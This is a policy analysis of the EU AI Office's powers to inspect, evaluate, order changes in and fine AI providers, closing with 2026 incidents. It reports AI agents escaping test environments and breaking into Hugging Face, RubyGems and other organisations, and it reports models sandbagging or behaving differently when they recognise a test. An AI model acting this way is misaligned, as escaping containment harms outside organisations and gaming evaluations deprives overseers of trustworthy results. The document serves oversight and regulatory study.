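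In countries that require a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it, and can do so in advance as a precaution. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious it is and how the company is involved. But the judge can't decide that the inspection is unnecessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

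EU competition law has a very similar division. This division prevents 27 national court systems from applying different standards, but it gives the company limited protection during the inspection, because the Court usually rules long after officials have copied the files. In competition cases, the Commission can't use evidence from an inspection if the Court later annuls the decision that ordered it, so officials have a reason to prepare their decisions carefully.

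The biggest limit on inspections is location, because officials can enter premises only in the EU, while many leading labs have their researchers and main computers in the United States. An office in Dublin or Paris may hold mostly sales, policy and legal staff. Officials may still be able to use the computers in that office to reach files stored elsewhere. In 2024, the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded emails stored in China. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend that demand, although this was only an interim ruling in a case about foreign subsidies.

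### No inspections of model providers

The inspection power in Article 75a applies only when the AI Office supervises AI systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the seven articles on supervising model providers (Articles 88 to 94), which cover monitoring, alerts, information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and procedural rights, but not inspections. The procedural regulation doesn't add an inspection power either. It can require a provider to give evaluators access to its systems, but it doesn't let officials enter an office without consent, seal it or question the staff.

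The omission is unusual, because the Commission can inspect companies under competition law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The articles on models also have no equivalent of the order to retain documents.

An investigator who suspects that a model is dangerous can often test the model itself, whereas one who suspects a cartel needs the companies' emails because the agreement may be recorded nowhere else. With the model's weights and the right tools, the AI Office can produce evidence that the provider never had.

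Testing a model can't show what its provider knew. Suppose a lab ran a test that showed its model could plan a cyberattack, then left the result out of its report. The AI Office could repeat the test to prove that the model has this ability, but it would need the original record or a witness to prove that the lab hid the result. It can request the record, but a lab that hid the result once may hide it again, leaving the AI Office dependent on a whistleblower.

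A lab that sells both a model and a chatbot is subject to both sets of powers. If officials inspect its office because of the chatbot and find the missing test result, they can probably use it against the lab as a model provider, because the rules on models are also part of the AI Act. But they can't use the chatbot as a pretext to look for evidence about the model. In 2015, the Court of Justice annulled two inspections of Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before they first entered the building.

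The gap in inspection powers is widest for a company that sells only a model. It may have no AI system in the AI Office's remit, in which case the Office has no grounds to enter its premises. Two labs with equally dangerous models could therefore face different powers because one also runs a chatbot.

Lawmakers could close the gap by extending the inspection rules in Article 75a to model providers, with the same judicial check. They should also add the order to retain documents, which might be more useful than the inspection rules because it also covers records outside the EU. Until then, the AI Office can make concealment riskier by asking for complete lists of tests, including failed and abandoned ones. If a lab then left out a result, the Commission could fine it for giving an incomplete answer to a formal request.

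### One evaluation from decision to report

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a released model with systemic risk is better at cyberattacks than its provider reported. The Office has consulted the AI Board, as the Act requires, and has a team of four evaluators. Neither the Act nor the procedural regulation specifies how long the evaluation should take, so the times in this schedule are assumptions.

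| Date in 2027 | Working days after the decision | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | The Commission adopts the access decision. It asks for the public version and a helpful-only version, access to internal signals, and at least 6,000 answers a minute. The provider must stop recording the evaluators' questions. |
| By 25 January | 10 | The provider opens access. |
| 26 January to 1 February | 11–15 | The team checks that it has the right versions and repeats some of the provider's tests. |
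| 2 to 22 February | 16–30 | It runs its main cyberattack tests on both versions. |
| 23 February to 8 March | 31–40 | It trains a copy of the model further and examines the internal signals, to look for hidden abilities. |
| 9 to 15 March | 41–45 | It repeats the surprising results and looks for errors in its own tests. |
| 16 to 22 March | 46–50 | It writes the report. |

The team works for 40 days, or about eight person-months. The provider can ask for more time to provide access if it gives reasons before the deadline. A two-week extension would push the report into April. If the AI Office needed an outside expert but had no standing list to choose from, the tests might not start until spring.

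The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators often get much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had only a week with each of two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The AI Office can take longer because it doesn't have to finish before a launch. But the public may be using a dangerous model in the meantime, so the Office should share any alarming early results with the people who can order safeguards.

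### How an evaluation can fail

A provider can formally comply and still disrupt the schedule by restricting access. It might open the interface on time but allow only 60 answers a minute, or provide the helpful-only version of the model without the tools that customers can connect to it. The procedural regulation bans constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation, so the AI Office can insist on better access, but if solving the problem takes ten days, the team loses a quarter of its time.

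METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Uuk recounts METR's warning that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Without such information, evaluators may not know whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that they set up the test badly. The AI Office can reduce this risk by asking for the provider's test reports before designing its own evaluation.

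**A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.** METR said its tests of o3 were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that they might not have detected the model deliberately doing badly. Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in its tests, but was concerned that this may have been partly because the model recognised that it was being tested.

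Switching off the provider's logs prevents a company from adapting its product to the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that cut their emissions only when their software detected a test. But a model may still detect a test from the question itself, without any help from its provider.

Evaluators can make their questions more realistic and read the model's written reasoning, but a capable model may still detect from small clues that it is being tested. With deeper access, evaluators can look for internal signals that appear when the model detects a test, weaken those signals and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

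The power to "modify" the system's state is important because without it, evaluators could observe the signals but not test what they do. BSA wanted the Commission to delete the word because it feared that officials might alter a live model. The final text keeps the word but refers to changes made "during interaction with the model". Evaluators can make such changes in a separate copy that no customer uses, and the AI Office should say so in its access decisions.

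None of these methods proves that a model is safe. Testers who train a model further may still miss an ability that a more skilled team would find, and researchers can't yet interpret most of a large model's internal signals. When testers find no dangerous ability, their report should therefore describe how hard they tried, for example how many attempts they made and which methods they used.

**The provider may replace the model before the report is ready.** A provider that releases a new version every six weeks will release at least one, and sometimes two, during the schedule's 50 working days. By 22 March, the team may have a careful report on a model that nobody uses any more. The provider can argue that the new version fixes the problem, and the AI Office can't check this without more tests.

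The old report can still prove that the lab broke the rules in January, and it remains relevant because a new version often shares weaknesses with the previous one. But it can't by itself justify restrictions on the new version. The AI Office's access decision should therefore require the provider to keep the tested version available until the evaluation ends and to give the team access to any replacement on the day of its release. The team could then run a short set of its most revealing tests on the new version in a few days, and repeat the full evaluation only if the results differed.

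## Ordering changes, accepting commitments and imposing fines

Suppose an evaluation in March 2027 shows that a released model is much better at breaking into company networks than its provider reported. The AI Office can talk to the provider, accept a binding commitment, order safeguards or take the model off the market. The Commission can also fine the provider. The powers over AI systems follow a similar sequence, but they are broader and the law describes them in more detail.

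### From dialogue to recall

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns. Talking first makes sense if a rule is unclear and the provider is cooperating. In the cyberattack case, talks alone would be too slow, because people are already using the model.

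Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a model's provider take measures, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request.

| Step | Models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Optional | Optional |
| Binding commitments | Only to reduce a systemic risk | To comply with any relevant duty |
| Order to comply | Only for the duties in Articles 53 and 54 | For any relevant duty |
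| Order to reduce a risk | After an evaluation has raised serious concern about an EU-wide systemic risk | Through an order to comply or product safety powers |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Available, after notice to the national authority |
| Daily penalties | No clear power | Available |

The Commission can order model providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain basic duties such as documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. Oddly, this power doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a lab protects its weights badly, the Commission can't simply order it to meet its cybersecurity duty. It has to evaluate the model and find a serious systemic risk, restrict the model, or fine the lab. Lawmakers could close the gap by extending the power to Article 55.

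In the cyberattack case, the evaluation is already complete, so the Commission can order safeguards such as better filters or closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. If these don't work, it could restrict the model to vetted security companies. Withdrawal is appropriate if no available safeguard reduces the danger enough.

For an AI system, the AI Office first sends the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It can then formally decide that the company has broken the rules and order it to comply within a reasonable period. The AI Office can also use the product safety measures in Article 16 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which include warning users and setting conditions for sale. If a chatbot hides that it is a machine, a new on-screen notice is enough to fix the problem without a recall.

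### Commitments

A company under investigation can propose its own solution, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For models, Article 93(3) allows this only if the model carries systemic risk and the commitment would reduce that risk, so a lab couldn't settle a copyright case this way. For systems, Article 75b allows commitments on any relevant duty of a provider or deployer, but the AI Office must reject, with reasons, any that can't ensure compliance.

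Commitments can fix a problem faster than a long dispute would, and the company usually knows best what is technically possible. But when the regulator accepts them, it doesn't establish whether the company broke the law, so other companies learn less about what the rules require, and people harmed by the product have less help in claiming damages.

Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, where the Commission can also accept commitments without finding an infringement. Under both competition law and Article 75b, the regulator can reopen a case if the facts change, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. Competition law also requires the Commission to publish a summary and give others at least a month to comment before it accepts commitments. The AI Act doesn't require this, even though companies that build on a model might quickly notice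 that a proposed safeguard wouldn't work in their products.

A regulator needs to monitor even clear commitments. In 2009 Microsoft promised the Commission that it would offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. From May 2011 to July 2012, the choice screen was missing for about 15 million users in the EU. The Commission, which had relied on Microsoft's own reports, fined the company €561 million in 2013.

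A missing screen is easy to see once somebody looks, but promises about a model's behaviour are harder to check. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. A promise to "strengthen safeguards against hacking" would be almost impossible to enforce. A better commitment would include:

- **A measurable result:** the model refuses at least 99% of 2,000 hacking requests.
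- **An independent test:** an evaluator approved by the AI Office runs it every month, keeps the requests secret and regularly replaces some of them.
- **Coverage of later versions:** the promise doesn't lapse when the provider replaces the model.
- **A consequence:** if the model fails, the provider disables its hacking-related tools within two days.

Even this version allows 20 failures in 2,000 requests, and those could be the most dangerous ones. So the evaluator should also report how much each answer would help an attacker.

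If a company breaks a commitment about a system, the AI Office can impose a fine and daily penalties. It is less clear whether the European Commission can fine a provider for breaking a commitment about a model. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring "a measure requested under Article 93", and a provider could argue that it offered the commitment and nobody requested it. The Commission's procedural regulation allows it to reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, but a provider may have settled before any proceedings began. The Commission could reduce the risk of being unable to impose a fine by formally requesting the promised measures in the same decision that makes them binding.

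The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments about systems, including the company's name and the main content of the decision. Article 93 does not require this for models, but the Commission should publish those decisions too, with trade secrets removed, so that customers and researchers can report a company that breaks its commitments.

### Urgent measures and the dispute over their legal basis

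Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures against a model provider before it opens proceedings for a fine. These can include keeping the model off the market. The Commission needs two things:

- **Urgency,** because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.
- **A *prima facie* finding of an infringement,** meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. In competition law, this takes less certainty than a final decision, as an EU court held in a 1992 judgment available from the legal database BAILII.

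The AI Act itself does not provide for interim measures against model providers. The procedural regulation is an *implementing act*, which the Commission adopts to apply a law and cannot use to change it. Its legal basis is two articles of the AI Act that let the Commission write rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3). It argued that existing law allows such measures only for AI systems, and that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it. If the power stayed, it wanted the Commission to have to prove a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power without adding that condition.

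Comparison with competition law supports the objection. The European Commission's *Legal framework for and the use of interim measures* (2024) quotes the article that expressly allows the Commission to order interim measures in competition cases. That article also requires a time limit, which Article 5(3) doesn't. The Digital Services Act also grants the power expressly, which shows that EU lawmakers can do so when they want to.

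The best precedent for the Commission is *Camera Care*, a competition case from 1980. The law then in force didn't mention interim measures either. Dechert's *EU Seeks to Impose Interim Measures in Broadcom Antitrust Probe* explains that the Court of Justice held that the power to end infringements implicitly included a power to order interim measures. A British member of parliament objected to the Commission's claims in the case, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that there was "no question" of the Commission extending its powers (Hansard's *HC Deb 26 March 1980 vol 981 c565W* (1980)).

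However, *Camera Care* concerned a power implied in the main law, so it doesn't show that an implementing act can create one. In 1984, the Court added that interim measures can't go beyond what the Commission could order in its final decision. A decision under Article 101 can impose a fine but can't take a model off the market, which makes the article a poor basis for an urgent ban.

Article 93 is a better basis because it already lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model where necessary, without opening proceedings for a fine. The Act also applies the hearing rules of product safety law to model providers, and in an emergency these rules allow an authority to act first and hear the company later. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes a quick way to use an existing power.

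A 2023 tax case suggests that this distinction matters. The Court upheld an implementing regulation on VAT because it only ensured that member states applied the main law uniformly, according to VATupdate's *Comments on ECJ C-695/20* (2023). Article 5(3) could probably pass the same test if it is read as a procedure for using Article 93, but not if it is read as a separate power. The Commission should therefore cite both articles in any urgent order. Citing Article 93 would also make the order easier to enforce, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring measures under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim measures.

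Uuk supported the power but criticised its restriction to the period before proceedings open, because a serious risk may emerge later. The final text keeps that restriction, but the Commission can still use Article 93 after opening a case. Uuk also wanted confirmation that interim measures cover models already on the market. The Act's definitions largely settle this, because "making available" includes a model's continued supply as well as its first release.

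Experience from competition law suggests that the Commission will rarely use interim measures. National competition authorities adopted only 95 interim decisions between May 2004 and June 2024. The Commission's 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was its first since 2001, according to slides from the College of Europe. The president of the EU's Court of First Instance suspended the 2001 order about five weeks after it was issued (*IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001)). The Broadcom order came almost four months after the Commission opened its investigation, which would be slow for an AI model that helps people break into networks.

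### Fines on model providers

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules on models, mishandled a request for information, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation.

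The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which includes the July 2026 changes, gives a single ceiling for all four kinds of infringement. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that don't comply with information requests or that deny access. Those figures appear in Article 99, not Article 101, and apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about AI systems.

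A large company can therefore be fined up to three times as much for a false answer about a model as for one about a chatbot. This difference is defensible because the AI Office can't inspect a model provider's offices and depends more on what the provider tells it.

When setting a fine under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take account of commitments made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 99's list for AI systems is longer and includes the number of people affected, cooperation with the authorities, and whether the company reported the problem itself. Article 101 doesn't mention self-reporting, but the Commission could publish guidelines offering lower fines to labs that come forward, as it does for members of cartels.

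### Fines and daily penalties for systems

Article 75c gives the AI Office the ceilings in Article 99:

- **Prohibited practices:** 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million
- **Other infringements, including broken commitments:** 3% or €15 million
- **Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information:** 1% or €7.5 million

The maximum fine is the higher figure in each pair for large companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 staff and meet certain financial limits. The lower figure also applies to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, except in cases of prohibited practices. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers, so even a small lab can be fined up to €15 million.

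The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to make a company answer a formal request, accept an inspection, carry out an order or keep a commitment. The daily cap is 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover, but read literally, the wording could allow 5% of a whole year's turnover for every day of delay. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would then owe up to €1 billion a day, and the penalty would exceed its annual turnover after 20 days. Lawmakers should use the wording of the Digital Markets Act, which clearly bases the cap on average daily turnover.

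The table shows the maximum amounts for two companies. It assumes that the start-up counts as a small or medium-sized company.

| Infringement | Turnover of €20 billion | Turnover of €50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Model: any infringement | €600 million | €15 million |
| System: prohibited practice | €1.4 billion | €3.5 million |
| System: other infringement | €600 million | €1.5 million |
| System: misleading information | €200 million | €500,000 |
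| System: each day of delay | About €2.7 million | About €6,850 |

The daily amount for the large company is €20 billion ÷ 365 × 5%.

As a model provider, the start-up could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its annual turnover, because the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For most infringements involving a system, its maximum is €1.5 million. The maximum is €15 million for every model provider with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission still has to keep each fine proportionate, so a small lab should pay far less for a minor documentation mistake. Lawmakers could extend the protection for small companies to model providers, but they should exclude models with systemic risk, because a lab with few sales can still build a dangerous model.

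The maximum fine can depend more on who owns the start-up than on its own sales. In *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, the law firm Freshfields interprets the percentages as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. On this reading, if the start-up belonged to a group with a turnover of €20 billion, its ceiling would be €600 million. The reading is well supported for AI systems, because Article 99 refers to an "undertaking", which can include a parent company. But a model provider could dispute it, because Article 101 refers only to the provider's own turnover.

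**Daily penalties for model providers probably don't exist yet.** Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the procedural regulation sets time limits for imposing one. But neither specifies when the Commission can impose such a penalty, by what procedure or up to what amount. Uuk pointed out this gap in the draft regulation and wanted the Commission to fill it there, but the final version doesn't. The regulation is an implementing act, which would have been a weak basis for a new penalty anyway, so Parliament and the Council would have to add the penalty to the AI Act.

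### What deters a provider

A large fine deters little if the company doesn't expect to pay it. Suppose a safeguard would cost the €20 billion provider €100 million in lost sales, and the provider thinks it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum €600 million fine for leaving the safeguard out. The expected fine is €60 million, so leaving it out looks profitable. It would stop looking profitable only if the chance of paying the fine were above about 17%. Most fines are well below the maximum, so the chance of being caught would have to be even higher.

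Delay weakens fines further. If the case took two years, as the one against X under the Digital Services Act did, a provider that released a new version every six weeks would have replaced the model about 17 times. The fine would punish the company, but it would not help people the original model harmed in the meantime.

Losing access to the EU market would cost more than a fine and take effect sooner. If 20% of the provider's turnover came from the EU, a complete ban would stop about €11 million in sales a day, four times the maximum daily penalty for a system. After 55 days, the lost sales would equal the maximum fine for a model.

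But a ban also hurts every hospital, school and software company that relies on the model, so a provider may doubt that the Commission would impose one. The threat of a narrower restriction is more believable. In the cyberattack case, the Commission could suspend only the model's ability to run code on other computers, or stop new customers from using it. The provider would lose some sales, but most existing customers could keep using the model.

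Daily penalties are more suitable for a company that refuses to cooperate, because they grow until it complies. At the maximum rate, they take 219 days to equal a fine of 3% of turnover, whatever the company's size. They deter less if the company earns more each day by delaying. Even so, extending them to model providers would probably help the AI Office more than raising the maximum fine, because its investigations depend on quick access to information and models.

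None of these penalties works equally well on every lab. A start-up that has raised €2 billion from investors but has a turnover of only €50 million could easily pay a €15 million fine. It may also have few EU customers to lose. An order to add safeguards before releasing its next model could influence it more than the fine.

### Recall after the weights are public

The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, although Article 93 uses both words for models. *Withdrawal* means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. *Recall* means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it.

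If a model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can carry out both in minutes by switching off access. If the model is open-weight, the provider can delete the files from its own website but cannot control copies people have already downloaded. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

Withdrawal can still reduce the number of new users. The provider could remove the official download, ask the main repositories to delete their copies, and warn companies that use the model. The preamble to the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the EU takes a similar approach to systems that make intimate images. If users get around such a system's safeguards, the provider's response only has to be reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

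How much this achieves depends partly on the model's size. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so most people would need a hosting company to run it. If the main hosts dropped the model, many users would lose access. But a model with 70 billion parameters can be compressed to about 35 gigabytes and run on a powerful desktop computer. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it to order a hosting company to delete copies.

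The most useful time to act on open-weight models is therefore before release. The Commission could order the provider to delay publication, but the AI Office may not receive the provider's report until release day and would rarely have enough evidence by then. A provider could instead commit to a staged release. It would offer the model through its own servers for 60 days, let independent evaluators test it, and publish the weights only if the results stayed within limits agreed in advance. If the tests revealed a serious danger, the provider could still switch the model off.

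## How the powers have been used so far

The AI Office's first major challenge came from safety tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI said its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. By early December, the Commission had asked both companies for information and received their replies, but had not announced formal proceedings against either.

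The closest precedent to reach a decision is the Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act, which took almost two years.

### From disclosure to inquiry

- **16 July 2026:** Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.
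- **31 July:** Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, reported Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later.
- **24 August:** The office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that week that it had started using its powers, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
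- **1 September:** The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).
- **9 October:** The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, the European Commission notes.
- **14 October:** News broke that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).
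- **4 December:** Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The reports differ on when the two companies received their requests. Stanciuc dates them to October, although the office had sent its first requests in August. The Commission has confirmed that both companies replied, but its published statements don't date the requests.

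October is plausible. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that not every provider had received the questions about safety, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been in talks with the Commission since July, may well have been among them. The two sets of questions also seem to differ. In August the office asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Bloomberg describes questions about the break-ins, including whether they affected any organisations based in the EU.

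Euractiv reports that the requests to the 30 companies concerned copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients are in the US, Europe and Asia.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Euronews describes the Commission as already "investigating" both labs. The word is fair in its everyday sense, but a request for information is only a preliminary step. The Commission can send one without suspecting a particular breach, and the company may hear nothing more.

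### Incidents the companies did not report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but did not file a report about an earlier incident at RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software. RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for four days from 12 May and remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

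The public learned of OpenAI's role only in September, from independent security researchers. OpenAI then said its agents had used the site to do harmless tasks and collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had turned into an improvised discussion forum.

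OpenAI may not have had to report either incident, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. A four-day freeze on new accounts may not count as serious harm to property. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since the one incident it reported appears to be its worst.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026; Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An agent that enters a company's network and leaves without damaging anything may cause none of the listed harms, yet the regulator would want to know about it because the next agent may cause damage.

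Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier by publishing a template for serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, but a company can still decide that an incident wasn't serious enough.

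The AI Office could narrow that discretion with guidance that lists reportable events. An obvious example is any unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's system, even if it does no damage. If the definition of a serious incident proved too narrow to cover this, lawmakers would have to change it. The office would receive more reports about minor events, which would add to a small team's workload, but a short form would be enough for most of them.

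The formal powers help once the AI Office knows about a problem. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The office could not compel access then, but now a refusal can lead to a fine. However, the power to request documents about an incident is of little use if nobody outside the company knows it happened. The known cases therefore can't show how many the office has missed.

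### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Both companies' models broke out during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a system or model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". MLex (2026) reports that, for this reason, lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the law needs an update.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Lawmakers had planned trials in mind, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool. The definition is a poor fit for a test that a lab meant to keep in a closed environment, even if the agent ends up attacking a real company.

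On the narrow reading, the model rules do not apply until a model is released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the AI Act "product legislation" in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Such laws regulate what a company sells, and their central concept is placing a product on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports this reading, because it excludes pre-release research models.

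The Commission prefers a broader reading. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. The early notification duty and Article 55's coverage of risks from development support this reading. So does the preamble, which calls for a report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident.

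The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, supports the same conclusion. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to protect their models throughout development, for instance by isolating the models so they can't copy themselves to an outside server.

None of this fully defeats the exemption. The preamble can't override an article, and a voluntary code can't extend the law to activities it excludes. A court could also reconcile the two sets of provisions by deciding that releasing a model triggers duties that also cover its earlier development. A company that sells a model would then have to be able to show that it managed the risks during development, but a company that never sells the model would have no duties to the AI Office for it.

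The result may differ between the two models in the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena name one as GPT-5.6 Sol and describe the other as a powerful, unreleased model. If OpenAI already sold GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU when it ran the test, the Article 2(8) exemption doesn't cover that part of the test, because it ends when a model reaches the market. The Commission's case is much weaker for the unreleased model, but it would improve if OpenAI later released that model in the EU, since the AI Office could then ask how the company had assessed the model's risks before the attack.

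The AI Office could avoid some of this dispute by treating the break-in as evidence about the company's safeguards in general, including those for models it already sells. If the same weak isolation surrounded those models too, the office wouldn't need to prove that the Act covers the unreleased one. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

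The Commission would still have to show a systemic risk at EU level, which may explain why it asked whether the break-ins affected organisations based in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, but European developers use its platform, so an attack on it can affect the EU market. An effect on the EU market may be harder to show for the three organisations in Anthropic's case, depending on who they are and what the models did there.

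Timing is a further obstacle to a fine. The break-ins that the companies disclosed in July all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so the Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a faulty risk assessment that the company never corrected or a required report that it never filed.

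Even if the broad reading is right, the available measures suit products better than internal tests. The Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, but neither affects a model that no customer can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they may require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problems.

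The Commission sees no need for new rules, and a spokesperson said the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but thinks the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

The Commission has the better reading of the text for models that a company already sells, but not for models that it only uses internally. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt models with systemic risk from the duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting. This would hardly affect university researchers, because very few can afford to train a model above the compute threshold. The large labs would have to document their internal tests more carefully, though signatories of the Code have already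 promised to do much of this.

### How long the case against X took

The Commission sent X its first formal request for information under the Digital Services Act on 12 October 2023, about illegal content and disinformation after the Hamas attack on Israel. It opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023.

| Stage | Date | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings open | 18 December 2023 | 0 |
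| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 207 |
| Decision and €120 million fine | 5 December 2025 | 718 |

The Commission found three breaches by X. The company let anyone buy the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts, without properly checking who they were. Its public database of advertisements was hard to use and lacked important information. X also unnecessarily obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

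All three breaches were fairly easy to observe from outside. An investigator could buy a blue tick or search the advertising database without help from X. The Commission finished these parts of the case first and left open the harder questions about illegal content and the manipulation of public debate. A case about what happened inside a lab's test environment would depend much more on the lab's own records.

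The Commission took about seven months to gather evidence and reach its preliminary findings on X, then almost 17 more to adopt the decision. During that second period, X had a right to see the file and reply, and the US government was putting pressure on the Commission. A larger technical team at the AI Office might therefore help it reach preliminary findings sooner but do little to speed up the final decision.

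After the decision, X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the blue tick and 90 to submit a plan for the other two problems. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026, so even a case the Commission has finished doesn't immediately establish what the law requires.

If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI on 15 December 2026 and took as long as it did with X, it would reach a decision on 2 December 2028. That would be four months after the deadline for its review of the AI Office's powers, so the review might have no finished case of this kind to draw on.

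This is only a rough guide. X was the first company the Commission fined under the Digital Services Act, and later cases may go faster once officials have settled the basic procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly admitted the central facts, which should save time, but the dispute over the testing exemption could add a good deal of time. One decision against a platform also can't show whether fines would change how AI developers behave, or whether the courts would accept the Commission's reading of the AI Act.

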